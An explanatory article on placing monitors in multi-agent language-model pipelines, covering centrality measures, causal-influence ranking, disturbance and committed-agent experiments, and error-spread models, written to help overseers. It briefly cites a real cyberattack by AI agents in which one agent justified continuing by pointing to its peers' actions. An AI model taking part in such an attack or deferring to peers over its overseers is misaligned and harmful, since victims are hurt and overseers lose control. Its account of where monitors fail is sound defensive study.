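# Where to place monitors in multi-agent AI pipelines

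## Agent pipelines, monitors and the placement problem

A multi-agent pipeline is software in which several language-model agents, each with its own role, complete a task by passing text to one another. One agent might split a request into parts, several others look things up, and another write the answer or act on it. An error in an early step can spread to later steps. Developers therefore add monitors, which are models, programs or people that inspect an agent's output and can flag, block or correct it. The placement problem is choosing which agents to monitor when there is not enough money or time to monitor them all.

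Two kinds of tools from network science apply to monitor placement. Centrality measures score each agent by its position in the pipeline. Influence-maximization algorithms use a model of how errors spread to search for the set of agents where monitors would stop the most damage.

### Agents and their wiring

An agent is a language model that works in a loop: it reads what has happened so far, chooses an action, sees the result and continues. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent by four parts: a reasoning policy (typically the language model), a set of actions it can take through tools such as web search, a memory, and a function that maps the history of actions and observations to the next action. A system of agents also has a shared environment, a pattern of communication and a policy for coordinating the work. Some systems have a handful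 of agents, but OpenAI used 10,000 on a single hard mathematics problem and reported a solution after 88 hours, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026).

A directed graph describes who reads whom. Each node is an agent, and an arrow from one agent to another means that the second observes the first one's output, the convention in *Topology Matters* (2025), a study of how agents leak the contents of their memory. A few shapes recur:

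- In a chain, each agent passes its output to a single successor.
- In a star, a hub exchanges messages with every other agent, and those others reach one another only through the hub.
- In a tree, one agent directs several, and each of those may direct more.
- In a complete graph, every pair of agents communicates.
- In a directed acyclic graph, an agent may have several inputs and several readers, but no path of arrows leads back to its starting point.

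Engineers often describe the same arrangements by who is in charge. In their paper on *InconLens*, a debugging tool for agent systems, Yan, Wen and colleagues (2026) distinguish centralized, hierarchical and decentralized designs from the shared message pool, which agents read from and write to when they choose. A message pool is hard to draw as a graph in advance, because any agent might read any message in it.

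### How an output becomes a premise

The mechanism is plain concatenation of text. In the formal account that Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MOC*, give of acyclic pipelines, an agent starts only after every agent that feeds it has finished. Its prompt then consists of its own instructions P, the task Q, and a context C made by joining its predecessors' outputs end to end. Its response is

R = f(P ⊕ Q ⊕ C),

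where f is the agent's language model and ⊕ joins two texts. Nothing in the formula separates a checked fact from a guess. A wrong figure enters the prompt in the same form as a right one, and unless the agent notices the mistake, it reasons from it.

In the usual scheme, an agent also sees only the outputs of its immediate predecessors, so an agent two steps downstream cannot compare a summary with the source. Guan and colleagues point out that intermediate agents paraphrase and summarize, and that omissions and biases build up over successive steps. They propose giving each agent the original outputs from several steps upstream. This lets agents check summaries against the source, but it also means an upstream error can enter more of the later prompts directly.

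How agents are connected affects how far small errors accumulate. *Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) compares a chain, a star and a mesh (in which peers exchange messages) on a 12-step task where a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had to track a changing state. In the chain, each agent passed its slight bias to the next, and the error drifted steadily in one direction. The star and the mesh included steps that combined several outputs, which averaged the biases and suppressed the drift.

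Kim and colleagues found that systems that pooled the outputs of isolated agents without checking them amplified errors 17.2-fold, while systems with a central coordinator amplified them 4.4-fold. They attribute the lower figure to the coordinator validating work before combining it. The two designs also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of a monitor, but it suggests that a check where many outputs are combined can substantially reduce error amplification.

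An agent can take reasons for acting from other agents, as well as factual claims. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a real cyberattack by AI agents in which one agent reasoned that it should carry on and cited its peers' actions as justification.

### Task graph and execution graph

Two graphs can describe the same pipeline. The task graph has one node for each agent and an arrow from each agent to every agent that receives its output. The execution graph unrolls the task graph over time, with one node for each message or step. The two graphs differ in structure when an agent acts more than once. Suppose a writing agent sends a draft back to a researcher for correction and then revises it. The task graph contains a loop between the two agents, but the execution graph runs from first draft to correction to second draft and never returns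 to an earlier node.

*BRA-Audit* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a method for scheduling audits while agents work, builds an execution graph of this kind. Its nodes are messages, tool interactions, retrieved evidence and intermediate results, each recorded with its time and the agent that produced it. An arrow means that one item depends on another. *From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime Graphs*, a survey by Yue, Bhandari and colleagues (2026), draws finer distinctions between the reusable template that a developer designs, the graph that a particular run uses, and the trace of states, actions, observations and costs that the run leaves behind. The run's graph can differ from the template because the system may drop, add or rewire agents to suit the input.

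An overseer who places monitors before a run can use only the template to decide where they go. Waiting gives the overseer better information but leaves less of the run to protect. Wang and colleagues compromise by updating the graph after each round of interaction and using it to choose audit points for the next round.

The unit of monitoring also depends on the graph. Monitoring a node in the task graph means inspecting everything that agent produces, while monitoring a node in the execution graph may mean inspecting a single message. Units can also be coarser. *AgentSoV* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which presents a statistical method for diagnosing agent systems, groups six steps of an example run into three stages: retrieval, reasoning and final response.

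### What a monitor does and what it costs

A monitor can detect an error, block the output that contains it, correct that output, or help locate the agent where the error began. Detection alone does not stop the error from spreading. In Wang and colleagues' design, an auditor placed at one agent checks every incoming branch back to the previous audit point, so it can catch mistakes that upstream agents made. If the work it checks looks safe, later agents may treat the audited output as trusted. If not, the system blocks the flow, rolls back the affected work and runs it again.

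Locating a fault requires different information from detecting one. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a system that must name the two Southeast Asian countries whose capitals are farthest apart. A web-searching agent wrongly returns Jakarta and Bangkok, and a coding agent builds an answer on that pair, so the final response is wrong. A monitor that sees only the final response may detect the error, but it can't tell which agent caused it, because the coding agent could have produced the same wrong answer from a correct search result. The monitor can tell the two cases apart by also inspecting the search result.

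Models that inspect text use tokens, the units in which they process text and providers usually charge. When Wang and colleagues raised the share of candidate points they audited from 20% to 100% on a set of hard reasoning problems, audit tokens rose from about 740 to 5,570. Earlier detection saved some rework, but total use still rose from 6,900 to 11,310 tokens. False alarms, which send sound work back for repair, also increased. On runs with no attack, auditors raised none at 20% coverage, but at full coverage the false-positive rate was 12% on the reasoning problems and 16% on an open-ended research task.

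Diagnosing failures with a language model can be slow and inaccurate. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model since overtaken by newer ones, review finished runs step by step and identify the faulty step. On a tool-use benchmark, the model took 16 seconds and about 3,600 tokens per run and identified the right step 9.7% of the time, slightly worse than random guessing.

Human attention is even scarcer. The five developers Yan and colleagues interviewed wanted summaries and checkpoints across runs, because finding the important moments by hand in long, irregular logs is slow and error-prone. In *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, Davenport (2026) estimates that people can follow perhaps fewer than ten agents. This is one writer's judgement, not a measurement, but nobody could read the logs of a thousand agents.

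Monitors can cover every action in a pipeline. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which one lead agent and 999 helpers produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. A classifier checked every shell command and file edit before it ran, and a second monitor reviewed every action offline. However, the task was unusually easy to monitor because the agents wrote their proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step, so no monitor had to judge whether the mathematics was right. Market analyses and purchasing decisions have no such checker. An overseer who can afford to run a cheap classifier everywhere may also still have to decide where to place an expensive reviewer.

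### The formal problem

Let V be the set of nodes in the graph and k the budget, counted as the number of nodes that the overseer can monitor. An objective f gives a value to every possible set of monitored nodes S. The placement problem is then:

maximize f(S) over all S ⊆ V with |S| ≤ k.

If some monitors cost more than others, a limit on total cost replaces the limit on their number. The budget can also be a number of monitor calls. Wang and colleagues use this kind of budget and measure tokens separately, because one call may cover much more work than another.

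Most of the difficulty sits in f. Call an agent contaminated if its output relies on an error, whether the error began there or came from upstream. A natural objective is the expected number of agents that the monitors save from contamination:

f(S) = E[N(∅)] − E[N(S)],

where N(S) is the number of contaminated agents with monitors at S and ∅ is the empty set. This objective treats all agents alike. An overseer who cares only about harmful actions would count those instead.

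Published methods are designed for other goals. Wang and colleagues minimize unchecked exposure. They give an output more weight the longer its agent has gone without an audit and the more outputs depend on it. They count that weight again in every later output it reaches without passing an audit point. Zhang and colleagues want to tell faults apart. For each stage, they compute a matrix of what its output reveals about the possible faults, then choose at most b stages to maximize the log-determinant of the summed matrices, so a stage adds little if it repeats what another stage already reveals.

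Trying every possible monitor placement is practical only for small systems. There are 15 ways to place two monitors among six agents, but about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to place ten among 1,000. Scoring each placement also requires either a model of how errors spread or many runs of the pipeline.

### The six-agent pipeline

A small invented pipeline makes the problem concrete. A company uses it to order a machine part.

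| Agent | Job | Receives from | Sends to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | Splits the request into questions | The user | Researchers A, B and C |
| Researcher A | Compares prices | Planner | Writer |
| Researcher B | Compares delivery times | Planner | Writer |
| Researcher C | Finds suppliers' order and payment details | Planner | Writer, Executor |
| Writer | Chooses a supplier and drafts the order | Researchers A, B and C | Executor |
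| Executor | Places the order | Writer, Researcher C | The outside world |

Only the Executor acts on the outside world. Its prompt contains the Writer's draft and a verbatim copy of Researcher C's findings, because an account number must be exact. If each agent runs once, the task graph and the execution graph have the same shape, with eight arrows and no cycles.

Four paths lead from the Planner to the Executor, and three of them pass through the Writer. The fourth goes through Researcher C alone, so even a perfect monitor on the Writer would miss a wrong account number sent that way. A monitor that checks the Executor's order before it goes out covers all four paths. But it would have trouble tracing a fault to its source, because a wrong price from Researcher A and a poor choice by the Writer can lead to the same bad order.

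### The argument for placing monitors by the graph

The argument for using network tools on such a pipeline is that an overseer can draw its graph, compute scores or simulate errors on it, and so find a placement close to the best the budget allows without waiting for many damaging failures. This argument has six premises.

1. The overseer knows the graph. The drawing includes every agent and every route by which one agent's output can reach another, shared files and memory among them.
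2. Position predicts influence. The agents that score highest on a centrality measure are the ones whose errors do the most damage downstream. Anyone who places monitors by centrality relies on this directly.
3. Errors spread as the model says. Influence-maximization algorithms need a rule for when a contaminated input contaminates its reader, such as a fixed probability for each arrow; *From Spark to Fire* (2026) fits rules of this general kind to agents in several wirings.
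4. The objective has diminishing returns. A new monitor never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller set inside it: whenever S ⊆ T and v is outside T, f(S ∪ {v}) − f(S) ≥ f(T ∪ {v}) − f(T). Mathematicians call such a function submodular. The premise matters because the standard shortcut, the greedy algorithm, places monitors one at a time wherever each adds most, and its performance guarantee depends on this property.
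5. Monitors work equally well everywhere. A monitor has the same chance of catching an error in the Planner's list of questions as in the Executor's order, at the same price and with the same rate of false alarms.
6. Sources of error do not react to where the monitors are. If the overseer moves a monitor from the Writer to Researcher C, every agent goes on making the same kinds of error, equally often and in the same places.

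## Centrality measures and whether position predicts influence

Centrality scores help an overseer place monitors only if position predicts influence. Testing this requires both the scores and a separate measurement of how much each agent affects the result.

### Five measures and the flows they assume

M is the adjacency matrix of the task graph, where M(v,u) is 1 if an arrow runs from agent v to agent u and 0 otherwise. The number of agents is n, and d(v,u) is the number of arrows on the shortest directed path from v to u.

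Degree counts an agent's arrows. In a directed graph it splits into two scores:

out-degree(v) = Σᵤ M(v,u), in-degree(v) = Σᵤ M(u,v).

Out-degree is the number of agents that read agent v's output, and in-degree is the number of agents whose output v reads. Degree suits a flow whose effect ends after one step, because it doesn't count the readers of v's readers.

Closeness measures how near an agent is to all the others. The usual formula is (n − 1) / Σᵤ d(v,u), which fails in most pipelines, because the distance to an agent that v cannot reach is infinite. A variant called harmonic closeness avoids the problem by adding up inverse distances and counting an unreachable agent as zero:

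H(v) = Σᵤ 1/d(v,u), over all u other than v.

Closeness gives higher scores to nodes that are reached sooner. It suits something that spreads along every route at once, because it always arrives first by the shortest path.

Betweenness measures how often an agent lies on the way between two others:

B(v) = Σₛ,ₜ σ(s,t | v) / σ(s,t).

Here σ(s,t) is the number of shortest paths from s to t, σ(s,t | v) is the number of those that pass through v, and the sum covers every ordered pair of other agents with a path between them. LibreTexts' *Betweenness Centrality* gives the example of a professor whose request must pass through other people to reach a university's chancellor. Those people gain power over the request, and the professor regains some independence by sending it through two departments. The formula suits an item that is in only one place at a time and always takes a shortest route.

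Eigenvector centrality gives an agent a high score if the agents it feeds have high scores:

x(v) = (1/λ) Σᵤ M(v,u) x(u),

where λ is the largest eigenvalue of M. (Many textbooks sum over incoming arrows instead, which rewards an agent for having important sources.) This measure suits influence that keeps circulating and may return to the same agent many times.

Descendant count is the number of agents that v's output can reach by any directed path, with v itself included:

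D(v) = |{u : u = v, or a directed path runs from v to u}|.

This measure gives the maximum number of agents that an error at v could contaminate, which is the number it would reach if every agent that read it accepted it and passed it on.

A centrality score can mislead when the real flow differs from the one its formula assumes. Borgatti (2005), in *Centrality and network flow*, sorts flows by the routes they take and by how they spread. A flow may follow only shortest paths, any path that never revisits a node, any trail that never reuses a connection, or any route at all. It may move from node to node, be copied to one neighbour at a time, or be copied to all neighbours at once. In simulations, the standard formulas gave fully correct results only for the flows they were designed for, and Borgatti concludes that the most common measures are unsuitable for most flows that researchers care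 about. A thesis on recorded traffic, *Analysis of network flows in complex networks*, likewise finds that real flows differ considerably from what centrality measures assume, which can make a node look more or less important than it is.

An error in a pipeline spreads to every agent that reads it, and it can take long routes as easily as short ones. Betweenness is a poor match because it suits things that pass to one agent at a time along the shortest route. Descendant count includes routes of any length, but it assumes that no agent ever notices or ignores the error.

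### Why eigenvector centrality fails without cycles

The agents of an acyclic pipeline can always be listed so that every arrow points forward. One such order here is Planner, Researchers A, B and C, Writer, Executor. With the rows and columns of M in that order, every 1 lies above the diagonal. The eigenvalues of such a matrix are its diagonal entries, which are all 0. The formula for eigenvector centrality divides by the largest eigenvalue, so here it would divide by 0.

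The usual way of computing the scores shows the same failure in slow motion. Software starts by giving every agent a score of 1, then repeatedly replaces each score with the sum of its readers' scores. On the six-agent pipeline, with agents in the order above, the scores go

(1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1) → (3, 1, 1, 2, 1, 0) → (4, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0) → (3, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) → (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0).

After k rounds, an agent's score is the number of routes of exactly k arrows that start from it. No route in this pipeline has more than three arrows, so every score is zero after the fourth round. In a graph with cycles, routes of every length exist, and the proportions between scores can converge.

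One fix is to ignore the arrows' directions. The Writer then scores highest, at 1.31 times the Planner's score, followed by Researcher C at 1.14, the Planner at 1, the Executor at 0.88, and Researchers A and B at 0.83 each. But this version also counts influence running backwards from the Executor to the Planner, even though the Planner never reads the Executor's output.

Katz centrality is a better repair. It gives every agent a base score of 1 and adds a discounted share of its readers' scores:

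K(v) = 1 + α Σᵤ M(v,u) K(u).

The discount α makes long routes count for less than short ones. An acyclic graph has finitely many routes, so the sum always exists. *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a related measure, Katz–Bonacich centrality, to score each agent's standing as a source of messages.

### Scores for the six-agent pipeline

The table gives the scores for the pipeline that orders a machine part. Betweenness is directed and unnormalized, and Katz centrality uses α = 1/2.

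| Agent | In-degree | Out-degree | Harmonic closeness | Betweenness | Katz | Descendants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 0 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 3.88 | 6 |
| Researcher A | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1/3 | 1.75 | 3 |
| Researcher B | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1/3 | 1.75 | 3 |
| Researcher C | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4/3 | 2.25 | 3 |
| Writer | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Executor | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Three shortest paths run from the Planner to the Writer, one through each Researcher, so each Researcher gets 1/3 in the betweenness column. The Writer gets 1 for lying between Researcher A and the Executor, and another 1 for lying between Researcher B and the Executor. The only shortest path from the Planner to the Executor goes through Researcher C, which gets another 1.

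Because of the parcel assumption, betweenness leaves out the three routes through the Writer, which are one arrow longer. *Centrality in valued graphs* (Freeman, Borgatti and White, 1991) proposes a version of betweenness based on network flow, which also counts longer routes. A simpler change, giving every route between two agents equal weight, raises the Writer's score from 2 to 3.25 and lowers Researcher C's from 1.33 to 0.83.

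The most important agent differs by measure. Descendant count, out-degree, closeness and Katz centrality all rank the Planner first. Betweenness and in-degree rank the Writer first, and the Planner's betweenness is zero because no agent comes before it. Whether the rankings differ depends on the shape of the graph. *A Graph-theoretic perspective on centrality* recounts how Freeman reduced the many published measures to degree, closeness and betweenness in 1979, and notes that all three are highest at the centre of a star. An overseer of a star-shaped system would therefore pick the same first agent with any of the three.

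Betweenness and descendant count both undervalue the Executor, the only agent that acts on the outside world. Descendant count ranks it last, and betweenness ties it with the Planner at zero. This is partly because the graph stops at the last agent. If the overseer adds a node for the outside world and an arrow to it from the Executor, the Executor's betweenness rises from 0 to 5, the highest in the pipeline, and the Writer's rises to 4. Descendant count still ranks the Executor last, because every agent gains one descendant. A small choice about what to include in the graph can therefore move an agent from the bottom of the betweenness ranking to the top.

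### Measuring causal influence

An agent's causal influence is how much the final output changes when someone replaces that agent's output and runs the rest of the pipeline as usual. If Y is the original final output and Y(v ← o′) is the final output after o′ replaces agent v's output, then the influence of v is the average distance between Y and Y(v ← o′) over many tasks and replacements.

Agents with the same position can differ widely in influence. Researchers A and B have identical scores in every column of the table. If all the suppliers charge nearly the same price but only one can deliver this week, a mistake by Researcher A will probably leave the order unchanged, while a mistake by Researcher B may send it to the wrong supplier. On the next order, Researcher A's mistakes might matter more.

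Giloni, Picardi and colleagues (2025), in *CAIR*, describe a method for ranking agents by causal influence. They borrow the idea from tools that explain a machine-learning model by altering its inputs one at a time and watching the prediction. The method does most of its work before the pipeline goes into service:

1. The developer supplies representative queries, one for each kind of task the system performs. CAIR runs each query normally and records which agents ran, in what order, and what each one read and wrote.
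2. For one agent at a time, a language model rewrites the recorded output. The new version must be as different as possible from the original but still plausible as an answer to the same input. The agents that come later then run again with the rewritten text.
3. CAIR converts the old and new final outputs to vectors with a sentence-embedding model and takes the cosine distance between them. This is the final output change, FOC. The same calculation on the agent's own old and new text gives the agent output change, AOC.
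4. A larger rewrite should produce a larger effect, so CAIR subtracts a correction: OC = FOC − AF × AOC. The factor AF is the share of the run that remains, counting the current agent. For the second agent of four, it is 3/4.
5. A rewrite can also change which agents run next. CAIR counts the additions, deletions and substitutions that turn the old sequence of agents into the new one, and calls this workflow change, WC.
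6. The influence score is 0.6 × OC + 0.4 × WC in the published experiments. An agent that runs several times keeps its highest score.

When a new query arrives, CAIR finds the most similar representative query and looks up its ranking. This takes far less time than a single call to a language model. The preparation is slower because each rewrite requires running the rest of the pipeline again. Analysing a run with J agent activations takes about J(J + 1)/2 model calls. The longest analysis in the study covered 13 activations and took 24 minutes. Giloni and colleagues estimate that 15 queries with 70 activations each would take about a week.

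The correction in step 4 favours agents that run late. Suppose that rewriting the Planner's questions changes both its own text and the final output by 0.6, and that rewriting the Executor's order does the same. The Planner, with the whole run ahead of it, gets OC = 0.6 − 1 × 0.6 = 0. The Executor gets 0.6 − 1/6 × 0.6 = 0.5. The last agent also has an advantage because its output is the final output. CAIR would tend to rank the Executor highly, while descendant count ranks it last, but CAIR's high ranking would be partly a result of how it calculates the score.

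Text distance is also an imperfect measure of damage. If Researcher C gets one digit of an account number wrong, the order's embedding will barely change, but the money will go to the wrong account. An overseer could replace the text distance with a check on the outcome, such as whether the right supplier received the right amount, and keep the rest of the procedure.

### Comparing CAIR with centrality

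To test the method, Giloni and colleagues generated 30 workflows that together perform 230 kinds of task. Ten run their agents in sequence, ten have an orchestrator that decides which agent works next, and ten have a router that sends each query down one of three branches. All are simple systems for jobs such as suggesting gifts or planning trips.

Nobody has a correct ranking of agents for such systems, so the researchers built a reference ranking. They ran each kind of task 150 times and trained a model to predict the final output from each agent's contribution. They then ranked the agents using SHAP, a standard method of dividing credit for a prediction among its inputs, and compared CAIR, betweenness and eigenvector centrality with this reference. Each cell below gives the percentage of cases in which a method matched the reference's top agent, followed by the percentage in which it matched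 the top two, in either order.

| Workflow | CAIR | Eigenvector | Betweenness | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 35 / 84 | 48 / 57 | 29 / 42 | 19 / 9 |
| Orchestrator | 100 / 66 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 17 / 7 |
| Router | 93 / 93 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 12 / 3 |
| All | 76 / 81 | 49 / 19 | 43 / 14 | 16 / 6 |

In the chains, eigenvector centrality found the top agent more often than CAIR did. Giloni and colleagues suggest that position matters a great deal there, because agents near the end have more influence on the final output. In the orchestrator workflows, every method identified the orchestrator, but centrality could not rank the other agents, which all connect only to the hub and so have equal scores. In the router workflows, centrality never found the top agent. The graph contains all three branches, but each query uses only one.

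These figures measure agreement with a reference that is also an estimate. When two members of the research team who had not worked directly on CAIR reviewed cases where it disagreed with the reference, they preferred CAIR's ranking 58% of the time, but only 48% of the time for routers. The comparison is therefore better evidence of how often centrality differs from CAIR and the reference, which both take the agents' behaviour into account, than of which of those two is right.

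A second test kept the graph fixed and changed the task. The eight agents, taken from a published example, were a top supervisor, a research team and a writing team, each team with its own supervisor. One query asked for research without a document, another for a document without research, and a third for both. Betweenness and eigenvector centrality gave the same ranking for all three, with all the ordinary workers tied. CAIR ranked the research supervisor second for the research task and the writing supervisor second for the writing task, as the researchers had expected. Three queries are very few, but a score computed from the graph alone could not have distinguished the tasks, because the graph was the same for each.

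Giloni and colleagues also used the rankings to place safeguards. In nine of the workflows, they attached toxicity filters only to the half of the agents that CAIR ranked highest. Compared with filtering every agent, this reduced running time by 28% and the rate of non-toxic outputs by 5%, or by 13% in orchestrator workflows. When they used the reference ranking to choose the half, the rate of non-toxic outputs fell by 11%. The reference was meant to be the standard for evaluating CAIR, so its worse result here is another reason to be careful with it. The experiment did not test filters on the most central agents or on a random half, so it cannot show how much an overseer gains by measuring influence before placing safeguards.

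### Moving a disturbance around a directed network

CAIR changes one agent at a time in a fixed system, while *ValueFlow* (Liu, Liu and Shen, 2026) puts the same disturbance at different positions and in different networks. It tests agents on values, such as equality or national security, from a psychological survey that lists 56 of them. Agents answer questions that bear on a value, and a language model scores each answer from 0 to 10 for how strongly it endorses that value. *ValueFlow* disturbs an agent by adding extreme answers from auxiliary agents to the agent's prompt.

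They define system susceptibility as the average shift in the final agents' scores divided by the size of the disturbance:

SS = (1/|O|) Σᵥ |y′(v) − y(v)| / Δ, over the output agents v in O.

Here y(v) is the score of output agent v without the disturbance, y′(v) is its score with the disturbance, and Δ is the size of the shift at the disturbed agent. A value of 1 would mean that the whole shift reached the end of the network.

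The tests covered a chain, a tree, a star, a mesh and two layered networks, all with the same small model, Qwen3-8B. Disturbances had more effect when they could reach more of the output agents and when they began at central positions instead of at the edge. Both results support the premise that position predicts influence. When the researchers used the shift actually achieved at the disturbed agent as Δ, average susceptibility was highest in the mesh (0.21) and lowest in the tree (0.11).

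A high in-degree at the disturbed agent weakened the effect, because answers from undisturbed agents diluted the extreme ones. This finding depends on the disturbance having entered through the prompt, where the extreme answers appeared beside other agents' answers. In the six-agent pipeline, the Writer's three inputs might dilute a bad price from one Researcher, but they would do less to offset an error the Writer made while drafting the order.

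The same experiments found large differences that position cannot explain. Liu, Liu and Shen measured how far a single agent's score moves for each unit of movement in the answers it reads. Averaged over all 56 values, this slope ranged from 0.32 for Llama-3.3-70B to 0.61 for Gemma3-27B, so replacing the model behind an agent could nearly double its sensitivity. The slope varied even more with the value being scored. In a layered network where every agent reads every agent in the previous layer, the researchers disturbed the whole first layer and tracked three values. The shift persisted through the later layers for a value with a slope of 0.98 but died away within the first few for one with a slope of 0.28. The wiring and the agents' positions were the same in both cases, so a centrality measure would have given identical scores.

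In most of these networks, agents answered the same question one after another, which is closer to a discussion than to a division of labour. One smaller test used a real task pipeline, in which a Planner outlined an opinion piece, a Drafter wrote it and a Reviser polished it. The researchers told only the Planner to hold a particular value strongly. On a scale from 1 to 7 for endorsing that value, the Planner's outlines scored 7.00, and the finished pieces scored 6.89 for one value tested and 7.00 for another. Without the instruction, scores stayed at 3 and 4 throughout.

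The two later agents passed on nearly everything, which supports the assumption behind descendant count that agents do not filter what they receive. But the outlines had already reached the top of the scale, so some weakening could have occurred without lowering the scores. The instruction always went to the Planner, so the results cannot be used to compare the Planner's position with the Drafter's or the Reviser's.

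### Hubs in populations of peers

The strongest evidence that position matters comes from populations of peers, where agents talk back and forth and no agent's work is an input to a larger product. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) studied the naming game, in which two agents meet, each picks one of two words, and they succeed if the words match. Each agent remembers its last five meetings. When a whole population plays the game repeatedly, all the agents usually settle on the same word.

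Simulating 10,000 agents with live language models would cost too much, so the researchers used probabilities that earlier work had extracted from four models. These gave each model's chance of choosing each word, given each possible memory. The researchers started with a population that had agreed on one word, then added committed agents that always used the other. They looked for the smallest share of committed agents that overturned the convention in at least half of the runs.

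Placement made a large difference to the share of committed agents needed. In a network with a few very well-connected hubs, the median share was 3% with the committed agents at the hubs, 16% at random positions and 35% at the least connected positions. In a network where most agents had similar numbers of neighbours, the medians were closer together, at 6%, 13% and 15%. In every condition tested, the share needed was no larger at hubs than at random positions, and no larger at random positions than at poorly connected ones.

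When committed agents were placed at random in the hub-heavy network, the share needed to change the population's word varied widely by model. Overturning the word that agents favoured took a median of 15% of the population for GPT-4o and 37% for QwQ-32B. For Llama-3.1-70B, moving agents away from the word they favoured less took only about 0.1%, so a handful of committed agents could do it from almost anywhere.

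The naming game gives hubs an advantage that most pipelines do not. In the main version, every connection is equally likely to produce the next meeting, so an agent with twice as many neighbours has twice as many meetings. Hubs in the study averaged 55 neighbours and the least connected agents 4.4, so hubs spoke more than 12 times as often. A Planner that runs once writes one list of questions, however many agents read it. Its readers also can't reply and get it to revise the list, whereas ordinary hubs in the naming game keep learning from their neighbours. The 3% and 16% figures are therefore evidence about agent societies and markets, and only a loose guide to a six-agent pipeline.

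Liu, Zhang and colleagues tested where to place capable agents, rather than stubborn ones. In their colouring task, each agent must choose a colour that differs from its neighbours' colours and can talk only to those neighbours. Some agents ran on a model with 7 billion parameters and the rest on a weaker one with 1.5 billion. Placing the stronger agents at the hubs rather than at the edge led to fewer clashes. The reduction grew from 1.5 clashes among 8 agents to 10.6 among 50.

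The gain depended on the network having real hubs. In a small-world network, where agents have similar numbers of neighbours and a few long-distance links, placing strong agents at the best-connected positions reduced clashes by 2.2 with 16 agents but increased them by 2.9 with 32. The researchers had not recorded results for each run, so they treat the reversal as unconfirmed.

Another of their experiments varied how much each agent read but kept the connections fixed. In a set of puzzles, every agent held a different clue, and the agent at the hub was confident in a wrong answer. Software ranked the messages available to each agent by connection and by the sender's centrality, then showed the agent only the highest-ranked ones. When agents saw very few messages, the others copied the hub and the group was right 9% of the time. Accuracy rose to 73% when they saw nearly all of the messages.

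Part of the hub's power in that experiment came from the software, which used centrality to decide whose messages to show. In a related test of numerical estimates, the group's error was about 42 when the software gave weight to centrality and 5.5 when it did not. Real pipelines also have components that choose what an agent reads, such as search tools and programs that shorten long histories. If such a component favours certain agents, they can have more influence than their position in the task graph would predict, and an overseer would have to inspect the component to detect this.

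Liu, Zhang and colleagues also tested their placement rule on MARBLE, a benchmark that divides work into separate milestones for each agent and scores them independently. MARBLE is closer to a task pipeline than the colouring game is. Placing strong agents at the centre did better by 0.61 in one replication and worse by 0.58 in another, and the researchers report this as a negative result. They attribute it to the lack of a shared problem on which a well-placed agent could help or harm the others.

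## Three models of how an error spreads

Influence-maximization algorithms account for how readily each agent accepts what it reads, which centrality scores leave out. Given a rule for this, an overseer can calculate the expected number of agents that end up contaminated when errors begin at any given set of sources. This number, which includes the sources, is the set's spread.

The standard rules come from research on marketing. In *Maximizing the Spread of Influence through a Social Network*, Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos (2015) asked which few people a company should win over first to get as many others as possible to adopt its product. They call a person who has adopted the product active. In a pipeline, an active person corresponds to a contaminated agent, the people won over first correspond to the sources, and an edge carries one agent's output into another's prompt. The same mathematics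 can describe both cases, although the company wants a large cascade and the overseer wants a small one.

An agent is contaminated only if it relies on an error, not if it merely mentions one. *From Spark to Fire* counts an agent as having adopted a false claim if its output entails the claim, or if its conclusion or action would no longer hold without the claim. A Writer that quotes a wrong price in order to reject it is therefore not contaminated, but one that picks a supplier because of that price is contaminated even if it never mentions the price.

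### The definitions

In the independent cascade, each arrow from agent u to agent v has a probability p(u,v). When u becomes contaminated, it gets a single chance to contaminate v, and it succeeds with that probability whatever has happened elsewhere. If it fails, it never tries v again. If S is the set of contaminated agents that v reads, the probability that at least one of them succeeds is

1 − Πᵤ (1 − p(u,v)), over all u in S.

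This formula has no term for clean inputs, so if the company adds a fourth researcher whose work is sound, the Writer's chance of picking up an error from Researcher A stays the same.

In the linear threshold model, agent v gives each agent u that it reads a weight b(v,u), and its weights add up to at most 1. Agent v also has a threshold θ(v), drawn at random between 0 and 1 with every value equally likely. It becomes contaminated once

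Σᵤ b(v,u) ≥ θ(v), over all contaminated u that v reads.

The threshold is random because the overseer doesn't know how much it takes to persuade this agent. If the weights add up to 0.8, the agent has a 20% chance of staying clean even when every input is contaminated. If the weights are equal and add up to 1, adding a sound input reduces the weight of each bad one. A fourth researcher, for example, would reduce the weight of Researcher A's error from 1/3 to 1/4.

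The general threshold model replaces the sum of weights with any function f(v,S) that gives a number from 0 to 1 for each set S of contaminated inputs. The function must be 0 when S is empty, and adding a contaminated input must never lower it. Agent v becomes contaminated once f(v,S) ≥ θ(v). Because every threshold is equally likely, f(v,S) is the probability that v accepts the error when the agents in S assert it. The other two models are special cases that use the formulas above as f.

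When f depends only on how many inputs contain the error, f is an adoption curve. The table gives the Writer's curve under three rules. Each cell is the probability that the Writer becomes contaminated, given the number of contaminated researchers.

| Rule for the Writer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent cascade, each arrow at 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.875 |
| Linear threshold, equal weights | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1 |
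| Accept a claim if two of three assert it | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

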